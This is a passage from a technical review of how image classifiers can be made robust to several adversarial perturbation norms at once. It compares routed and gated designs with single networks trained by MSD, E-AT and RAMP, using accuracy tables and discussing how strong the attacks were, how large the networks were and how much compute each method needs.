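A more direct test is to train on two perturbation types and attack with the third. Liu and colleagues trained two more gated versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, each with three branches instead of four. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly under PGD attacks.

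| Network | Trained on | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Clean images only | 89.7 | 31.7 | 32.1 | 3.2 |
| Gated | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 80.7 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 60.1 |
| Gated | ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 81.3 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| Gated | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 81.1 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 56.8 |

Without ℓ2 training, the gated networks' accuracy under the ℓ2 attack falls from 69.5% to 41.8%. Without ℓ1 training, their accuracy under the ℓ1 attack falls from 58.5% to 40.9%. Both reduced accuracies are less than 10 points above the undefended network's, so the gated networks gained only about a quarter to a third of the robustness that training on the missing type would have added. This appears to support separate domains.

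An ordinary ResNet-20 with no gates, trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, keeps 60.4% accuracy under the same ℓ2 attack, 18.6 points more than the gated network trained on both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Croce and Hein, using a larger network and stronger attacks, also found that training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ gave good robustness to ℓ2. Ordinary networks therefore learn features from other perturbation types that work against ℓ2. The gated network either doesn't learn these features or doesn't use them on ℓ2 images.

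The branches may be the reason, because a gate that has never seen ℓ2 images can only treat them as clean, ℓ1 or ℓ∞, and many may get the statistics for clean images. Blending the branches is probably not the cause, since a version with hard gates had a similar accuracy of 40.2%. Forcing every ℓ2 image through the ℓ∞ branch would show whether the robust features are present but unused.

The ℓ1 result is more consistent with the results for single networks. Under the same ℓ1 attack, a specialist trained only on ℓ2 keeps 39.8%, almost the same as the gated network trained on ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ specialist keeps only 18.7%. Training on ℓ2 therefore gives some robustness to ℓ1, and adding ℓ∞ training contributes little or nothing more.

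The same table contains evidence for shared features. Adding ℓ2 to a gated network trained on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ raised accuracy by 1.1 points under ℓ1 attacks and 2.9 points under ℓ∞ attacks. Adding ℓ1 to the network trained on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ raised accuracy by 4.1 points under ℓ2 and 3.3 points under ℓ∞. If the types competed for the shared filters, a third type should have lowered these scores. Each added type also supplies another batch of training images per step, which could explain part of the gain.

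All these figures come from PGD, which badly overestimates the robustness of some networks in the same study. For example, a network with two normalisation branches and a gate keeps 60.5% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but only 20.8% under C&W, a stronger ℓ2 attack. An overestimate of that size could reverse the order of the networks in the table, so the results for left-out perturbation types are more useful as hypotheses to test than as evidence.

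### Why experts learn the same thing

The most direct evidence from mixtures of experts is Kim and colleagues' finding that a naive mixture duplicates shared features and routes all perturbation types alike. Its gates do not learn from type labels, unlike those in gated batch normalisation, and training evidently put little pressure on them to separate the types, even if they could have done so. If different parameters for each type greatly reduced the loss, training should have pushed the gates towards using them. The lack of separation is what we would expect if most of the useful features are shared.

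However, experts can also end up alike because of how they are trained. If two similar experts receive the same mixture of images, they learn the same features, and training doesn't push the gate to change its routing, even if there is a better way to divide the images between them. Kim and colleagues treat the similarity as a problem to fix, and RoME's higher union accuracy is some evidence that ordinary training misses useful features specific to particular perturbation types.

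RoME's structure also resembles the formula at the start of this section, with the shared weights as θ₀ and each low-rank expert as a small Δ. Raising the experts' rank would be a good way to test how much the weights must differ between perturbation types. If accuracy stopped rising at a low rank, the type-specific part would be small. If it kept rising until the experts were as large as the shared layers, the separate-domain hypothesis would be much more plausible.

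### Conflicting gradients

Training for one type can harm another only if the two call for opposite changes to the same parameters. Let g_p be the gradient of the loss against type p. A training step of size η against that loss changes the loss against another type q approximately as follows:

$$L_q(\theta - \eta\, g_p) \approx L_q(\theta) - \eta\; g_q \cdot g_p .$$

A training step against p also helps against q if the inner product is positive, but makes the classifier more vulnerable to q if it is negative. In the negative case, giving the two perturbation types different parameters removes the conflict.

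*TaFD* uses a first-order analysis of gradients to argue that joint training suffers from such conflicts and needs to separate the types. It places the conflict particularly between ℓp attacks and semantic attacks, such as colour changes, and finds that the two groups also differ in spatial frequency (how finely their patterns vary across the image). The argument is plausible for attacks this different, but it does not follow that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks conflict in the same way.

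Liu and colleagues looked for differences in frequency among the ℓp types. They added noise of one frequency at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured the errors of an undefended network and three specialists. The ℓ2 specialist was more vulnerable to high frequencies and less vulnerable to some low ones, while the ℓ∞ specialist did comparatively well at middle frequencies. They infer from this that the perturbation types have different frequencies, but the test measures the weaknesses of the trained networks, not the frequencies in the perturbations. The ℓ1 specialist's results are also poor evidence because it was trained with a weak attack.

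### Which layers need to differ

Zhang and Wang used layer scores to place their experts, and these scores give some evidence about where the type-specific part may lie. In ViT-Tiny, a few of the 12 blocks scored much higher than the rest. Some of these mattered for every objective, while others mattered to different degrees for clean and attacked images.

This measure squares the gradients, which removes their sign, so a layer scores equally high whether ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training would push its weights in the same direction or in opposite directions. A high score therefore does not show that a layer needs separate versions. The inner product of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ gradients would distinguish the two cases.

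Varying the number of expert layers gives better evidence. On CIFAR-100, going from three to five raised accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations from 36.5% to 40.3% and against ℓ∞ perturbations from 19.7% to 21.8%. Going from five to seven barely changed these accuracies, to 40.4% and 21.2%. A network therefore seems to need separate versions of only some of its layers, as the shared-feature hypothesis predicts.

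This result is not decisive, because each extra expert layer also lets fine-tuning adjust more of the network. The tolerance rule also excludes the most specialised networks, which would benefit most from many separate layers.

The curve that supplies these experts shows which perturbation types compete. For a fully trained curve, Zhang and Wang report average accuracies of 35.3% against ℓ2 (with a variation of 2.1 points), 18.8% against ℓ1 (7.4 points) and 16.8% against ℓ∞ (3.7 points). Their text doesn't define the variation, but its size suggests it is the spread between positions on the curve. If so, moving from the ℓ1 end to the ℓ∞ end trades robustness to ℓ1 for robustness to ℓ∞, while robustness to ℓ2 hardly changes.

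ℓ2 accuracy peaks at two points between the endpoints. A difference in training could be enough to explain this, because the networks between the endpoints learned from ℓ2 attacks directly when the curve was trained against all three norms, while the endpoints did not. The peaks might also reflect ℓ1 and ℓ∞ features combining into ℓ2 robustness, which would agree with Croce and Hein's geometric argument, but they are not enough to show it.

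### Averaging the weights of specialists

A model soup is a single network whose parameters are a weighted average of those of several networks,

$$\theta = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1 .$$

A model soup combines the parameters of several trained networks into one network. Unlike Zhang and Wang's curve, it involves no further training to find good networks between the originals, so it is a stricter test of whether specialists share their features. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) combined networks robust to different norms. Changing the mixing proportions moved robustness smoothly from one norm to another. Some soups were robust to every norm without joint training on all of them, and some resisted a norm better than the specialist for that norm.

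It is hard to see how averaging specialists' weights could work if they relied on entirely different features. However, the specialists in these soups were all fine-tuned from the same robust network, so they began with the same features. Averaging networks that were trained separately from the start usually fails, even when they have learned the same features. For example, one network's first filter might detect horizontal edges and its second vertical edges, while another network has them in the opposite order, so each averaged filter would mix the two.

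The soups therefore show that a network robust to one norm can become robust to another while keeping most of its original features. Croce and Hein easily fine-tuned networks from one norm to another, which suggests the same. The soups do not show that specialists trained separately would learn the same features.

In *Generalist++* (2025), several base networks each learn one task, such as accuracy on clean images, robustness to ℓ∞ or robustness to ℓ2. During training, the method repeatedly averages their parameters into one global network and sends the result back to the base networks, which keeps their parameters from diverging too far. Its versions for several norms combine ℓ∞ with ℓ2 but leave out ℓ1, so they avoid the pair that conflicts most, ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

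### Specialists that teach one network

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to match the class probabilities of another, the teacher, without averaging their weights. In *Mutual Adversarial Training*, Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021) applied it to several norms by training four networks together: one specialist each for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and a generalist that learns from all three. The specialists also learn from each other.

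In the version based on worst-case training, the generalist first finds which type k gives the most damaging perturbation δ_k for an image x. Its loss is then

$$(1-\alpha)\,L\big(p_0(x+\delta_k),\,y\big) + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_k(x)\,\|\,p_0(x+\delta_k)\big).$$

Here p₀ and p_k are the class probabilities of the generalist and of specialist k, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term rewards the correct label, and the second rewards giving the attacked image the same probabilities that the specialist gives the clean image. α sets the balance between the two terms.

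The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that ResNet-18 classifies correctly. Only the generalist classifies images at test time, so there is no router.

| Network | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 specialist | 90.2 | 46.6 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| ℓ∞ specialist | 83.3 | 16.0 | 57.3 | 50.7 | 15.6 |
| "Max" | 81.0 | 39.4 | 61.7 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| "Max", with teachers | 84.5 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 51.1 | 48.0 |
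| "Avg" | 84.6 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| "Avg", with teachers | 86.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| MSD, with teachers | 84.2 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 48.8 | 47.7 |

The "max" generalist beats the ℓ2 specialist against ℓ2 and slightly beats the ℓ∞ specialist against ℓ∞. It also easily beats an ℓ1 specialist against ℓ1, but that specialist kept only 7.9% accuracy and was again too weak for a fair comparison. One set of parameters can thus match these specialists on their own perturbation types.

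The comparison favours the generalist because the specialists in the table were trained without teachers. In a separate experiment with ℓ∞ attacks alone, Liu, Lau and colleagues found that learning from a second robust network raised accuracy under PGD from 49.5% to 57.2%. A specialist trained with a teacher could therefore score about 6 points above the generalist's 51.1% against ℓ∞ attacks, in which case a small type-specific part could still help.

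The benefit of teaching also depends on the baseline. Teaching adds 13.1 points to the union accuracy of "max" but only 0.7 to that of MSD. Without teachers, the "max" network reaches only 34.9%, whereas Croce and Hein measured 44.0% for the same strategy in a similar network, so much of the 13.1-point gain may be due to a weak baseline.

Liu, Lau and colleagues conclude that the generalist inherits the specialists' robustness. But the generalist receives only class probabilities for the clean image from each specialist. These may indicate that a cat looks a little like a dog, but they contain no direct information about how the specialist resists a perturbation. Training on these softer labels can reduce overfitting, which may explain much of the gain.

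Their experiment with two ℓ∞ networks shows that networks can make matching predictions without learning matching features. Perturbations made against one network left its partner with 63.5% accuracy, whereas a direct attack left the partner with 57.2%. Attacks against three unrelated networks left it with 62.5% to 63.1%, so training together did not make the two networks any more alike in what fools them. The pair did become more robust to perturbations that neither had trained on, so some of what they learned evidently helps well beyond the ℓ∞ ball. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 46.3% under fog and from 51.3% to 56.7% under elastic deformation.

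### Which findings depend on weak attacks

The results for left-out types are the least reliable, because they come from PGD alone and from a design that shows signs of gradient masking. The generalist's scores are somewhat more reliable, because Liu, Lau and colleagues attacked it with a broad set of methods, including some that need no gradients, and ran each from ten random starting points. But they did not use AutoAttack, and their ℓ1 attacks did not include the stronger one that Croce and Hein introduced the same year. Of the generalist's scores, the ℓ1 figures are therefore the most likely to drop under a stronger attack.

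The pattern among the norms has firmer support. Croce and Hein used strong attacks when they found that training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together gives robustness to ℓ2 perturbations, and Zhang and Wang used AutoAttack along their curve. Both studies tested ordinary networks, which have no router to interfere with the attacks. The comparison of three, five and seven expert layers also used AutoAttack, but on routed networks, where an attack on the router could remove the gains.

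Weak attacks can also affect findings that don't rely on accuracy scores. The normalisation statistics come from images that PGD produced, and ℓ1 PGD may have used only a fraction of its budget, so a stronger ℓ1 attack could produce quite different statistics. The duplicated experts that Kim and colleagues describe arose during training, so weak test attacks cannot explain them. The training attacks could have caused the duplication if they were so weak that the perturbation types didn't need different treatment.

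## Do routed designs beat one network trained on every type?

The published evidence doesn't clearly show that routed designs beat one network trained on every type. Gated batch normalisation and Robust CurveMoE both outscore the single networks in their own papers, but neither paper includes a single network as large as the routed one. Methods for training single networks have also improved since 2020, so a routed design now has to beat newer methods as well as MSD.

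### The strongest single networks

Croce and Hein turned their geometric argument into a training method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), which alternates between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks and leaves out ℓ2. An epoch of E-AT takes about as long as an epoch of training against one norm. Three epochs on CIFAR-10, or one on ImageNet, can extend a network's robustness from a single norm to all three.

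Jiang and Singh (2024) observed that such fine-tuning quickly destroys some of the network's original robustness. If the network was first trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, their method, *RAMP*, penalises differences between its class probabilities under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, but only on images that the network still classifies correctly under ℓ∞ attack. RAMP can also add the useful parts of the updates from ordinary training on clean images.

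| Method | Data | Network | Starting point | Union accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ specialist | 42.2 |
| E-AT | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ specialist | over 51 |
| RAMP | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | random weights | 44.6 |
| RAMP | CIFAR-10 | best fine-tuned network | robust network | 53.3 |
| RAMP | ImageNet | best fine-tuned network | robust network | 29.1 |

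The two E-AT rows for CIFAR-10 use the same method but differ by about 9 points. WideResNet-70-16 has about 267 million parameters, more than 20 times as many as ResNet-18, and it was already one of the most robust ℓ∞ networks available before Croce and Hein fine-tuned it. Its 53.3% is higher than the 48.7% that Liu and colleagues reported for their gated ResNet-20, but the networks are too different for this comparison to show much about routing.

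*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to RAMP's training and reports state-of-the-art union accuracy on CIFAR-10 with PreAct ResNet-18 for two sets of radii. One set lowers the ℓ∞ limit to 2/255 and the other raises the ℓ2 limit to 1.5, so neither score is comparable with those in the table.

The radii also affect how hard the task is for a single network. Croce and Hein's formula gives a radius of only about 0.31 for the largest ℓ2 ball inside the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls when the ℓ∞ limit is 2/255, less than the 0.5 required. The hull also falls well short when the ℓ2 limit is 1.5, so in both settings training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ alone no longer covers ℓ2, even for a linear classifier. Jiang and Singh similarly criticise E-AT for not adapting to different radii.

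### Why MSD has so many scores

Maini and colleagues report a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD on CIFAR-10, but Liu and colleagues measured 37.9% at the same radii.

The first score comes from a PreAct ResNet-18, which is about 40 times as large as the ResNet-20 that produced the second. Maini and colleagues restarted most attacks ten times but tested only the first 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. They also left out attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs, because the true gradients were available.

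Liu and colleagues used five restarts for most attacks and added AutoAttack for ℓ∞. Their MSD network keeps 42.6% accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps, so its union accuracy would be at most 42.6% even without AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore explains at most 4.7 of the 9.1 points between the two scores. The rest must come from the network, the training settings and the remaining differences between the attacks.

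The discrepancy is larger on MNIST, where the radii are again the same. Maini and colleagues reported 58.4% for MSD, but Liu and colleagues measured 38.9%. The gated network leads MSD by 30.0 points using the lower score, but would lead by only 10.5 using the original. Training settings may matter a great deal, since only about 40% of MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy when Maini and colleagues varied those settings on MNIST.

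Even the ranking of the simpler baselines changes between papers. Averaging beats worst-case training by 5.7 points in Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results but loses to it by 3.9 points in Croce and Hein's.

The studies also differ in pre-training, attack radius and dataset. Some of the best single-norm networks were also trained on unlabelled or synthetic images, and networks fine-tuned from them inherit that advantage. Among the routed designs, Cheng and colleagues tested MoRE with an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, twice the usual size. Zhang and Wang used ImageNet-100, which has a tenth as many classes as ImageNet, so their scores cannot be compared with RAMP's 29.1%.

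### What a fair comparison needs

Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiment is a good example of how to compare single-network methods. They took one ℓ∞-trained PreAct ResNet-18, fine-tuned it for three epochs with each of five methods, and repeated this with five random seeds. SAT, one of the five methods, picks one norm at random for each batch.

| Training after the ℓ∞ stage | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union | Seconds per epoch |
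|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 7.7 | 59.8 | 48.1 | 7.7 | 151 |
| SAT | 83.5 | 47.4 | 68.0 | 43.5 | 41.0 | 161 |
| Averaging | 84.2 | 46.9 | 68.4 | 43.3 | 40.6 | 479 |
| Worst-case | 82.2 | 46.1 | 67.0 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 47.2 | 67.1 | 44.9 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 48.7 | 68.1 | 44.3 | 42.2 | 160 |

With the same starting weights and attacks, the five methods differ by only 2 points on the union, much less than MSD's scores differ between papers. The comparison still isn't equal in compute, because E-AT could run nearly twice as many epochs in the time MSD takes.

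A routed design should be compared with two single networks. One should have as many parameters as the whole routed system, including its gates, to test whether the gain comes from size alone. The other should use the same computation per image, since a network with hard routing stores more parameters than it uses on any one input. All three should start from the same weights and have the same total training budget, including the training of any specialists the routed design needs. The attacks should use the same radii and images for all three, and those on the routed design should also go through its router.

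Gated batch normalisation fails the size condition, mainly because of its gates. When Liu and colleagues discuss parameters, they count the extra means and variances but not the gates. Every gate in their ResNet-20 after the first has two fully connected layers, with 512 and 4 outputs. If these 18 gates receive only one average per channel, they have about 390,000 parameters, more than the roughly 270,000 in the ResNet-20. If they receive the full feature maps, they have about 88 million. Even by the smaller estimate, the gated network is about as large as a standard ResNet-44, but the MSD baseline is a plain ResNet-20.

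However, size alone probably doesn't explain the gated network's score. The two-branch network has similar gates and took almost as long to train, but its union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 20.7%, lower than the plain averaging network's 28.2%. This is the closest the paper comes to an equal-size comparison, but both larger networks use routing, so we can't tell from it how a larger single network would have scored.

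Zhang and Wang cite E-AT but don't compare Robust CurveMoE with it, even though E-AT can fine-tune networks like their ℓ∞ endpoint. Their baselines also don't include a larger single network. Their union scores come from AutoAttack alone, without the attack on the router.

The size condition should be easier to meet for RoME, the design by Kim and colleagues, because a single network of equal size would be only slightly larger than RoME's shared backbone.

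Jiang and Singh object to ensembles in general because an ensemble's performance depends so heavily on recognising the attack. Routing also has less to gain over their own method, RAMP, whose ResNet-18 reaches 44.6% without a router, only 3.5 points below the limit for a perfect router with Croce and Hein's specialists.

### What routing costs

Liu and colleagues timed their ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, with 40 epochs of training for each method.

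| Method | Training, hours | Seconds to classify 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| MSD | 7.7 | 0.61 |
| Worst-case | 12.4 | 0.58 |
| Averaging | 20.4 | 0.60 |
| Two branches with gates | 30.4 | 1.9 |
| Gated batch normalisation | 31.1 | 2.0 |

Gated batch normalisation takes four times as long to train as MSD and more than three times as long to classify an image. Liu and colleagues describe its computational demands as comparable to those of the baselines, which is fair only for the two-branch network. In the 31.1 hours gated batch normalisation took to train, MSD could have trained for about 160 epochs instead of 40, although longer training might not have helped it.

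Going from two branches to four adds only 0.7 hours to training and 0.1 seconds to classification, so the gates seem to cause most of the slowdown at test time. Much of the extra training time comes from the attacks. Averaging, which also trains on clean images and all three kinds of attacked image, takes 20.4 hours. The timings also depend on the code. Averaging takes 65% longer than worst-case training here but only 3% longer in Croce and Hein's experiment.

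Systems made up of whole models need more storage. At four bytes per parameter, a ResNet-18 is about 45 megabytes, so seven experts, as in MoL, would need about 313 megabytes. Pruning each expert to a quarter of its weights reduces this to about 78 megabytes, plus the space needed to record which weights remain.

Training three specialists, each on a different perturbation type, takes about as much compute as training one network on all three types with averaging or worst-case training, because each specialist needs only one attack per image. This comparison excludes the compute for the router.

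Robust CurveMoE saves storage by copying only three layers, but Zhang and Wang give no parameter counts. The standard version of their network, WideResNet-28-10, has 36.5 million parameters. If each expert layer is a single convolution, copying the network's narrow early layers adds about 2 million parameters, while copying its widest layers adds about 33 million.

The training times for Robust CurveMoE are also hard to interpret. With three expert layers, training took 14.6 hours on CIFAR-100 and 15.5 hours on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100, four more expert layers added 20.9 hours, or about 5.2 hours each. At that rate, the first three layers would account for the whole 14.6 hours, leaving no time to train the endpoints or the curve. The reported time therefore probably covers only the final fine-tuning. The increase is surprising in any case, because with top-1 routing, extra experts should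 add almost no computation. Zhang and Wang don't report the inference times needed to check this.

In Croce and Hein's timings, one MSD epoch takes about as long as two single-norm epochs. Measured in single-norm epochs, the two endpoints take 300, the partly updated curve about 64 and the fine-tuning about 100, for a total of roughly 460. Training only the ℓ∞ endpoint and fine-tuning it with E-AT would take 153, if three epochs of fine-tuning are enough on CIFAR-100 too.

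RoME's low-rank experts should need little extra storage, but they don't reduce the computation needed for the training attacks, which usually take up most of the time in adversarial training.

### Where routing could still pay

Routed designs are most promising for adding a perturbation type to an existing defence. In the fine-tuning experiment, E-AT raised the ℓ∞ specialist's accuracy against ℓ1 from 7.7% to 48.7% but lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy from 48.1% to 44.3%. A routed system could avoid that loss by leaving the specialist unchanged, as long as the router's mistakes rarely caused misclassifications.

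The new specialist need not take long to train either. Croce and Hein found that three epochs were enough to move a CIFAR-10 network's robustness from one norm to another, so a defender could make several specialists from one robust network. But a single network can also learn a new norm in three epochs, and it needs no router. Routing is worth its extra complexity only if the 3.8 points of lost ℓ∞ accuracy matter, or if new types arrive so often that the losses accumulate.

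*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* addresses this second situation. It adds a new router at each stage of training, so the model can learn to handle a new attack without overwriting the earlier routing. An extra network guides the choice of router, which gives an attacker one more component to target.

Routing may also suit perturbation types that conflict more strongly than the three norms do. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured conflicts between 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, starting from an ℓ∞-robust network. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, such as natural corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks reduced ℓp robustness. This suggests using a single network for all the norms and separate experts only for the semantic types that reduce ℓp robustness when trained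 on. When the router is unsure of an image's perturbation type, it could send the image to the general network, which has at least some resistance to most types.

Ordinary fog and blur are not designed to mislead the router, so its accuracy on normal test images would be a reasonable guide to its performance. A single network is already a strong competitor on common corruptions, where Jiang and Singh report 75.5% average accuracy. They report only 26.1% union accuracy against adversarial attacks absent from training, which leaves more room for improvement, but a router has no training examples of those attacks either.
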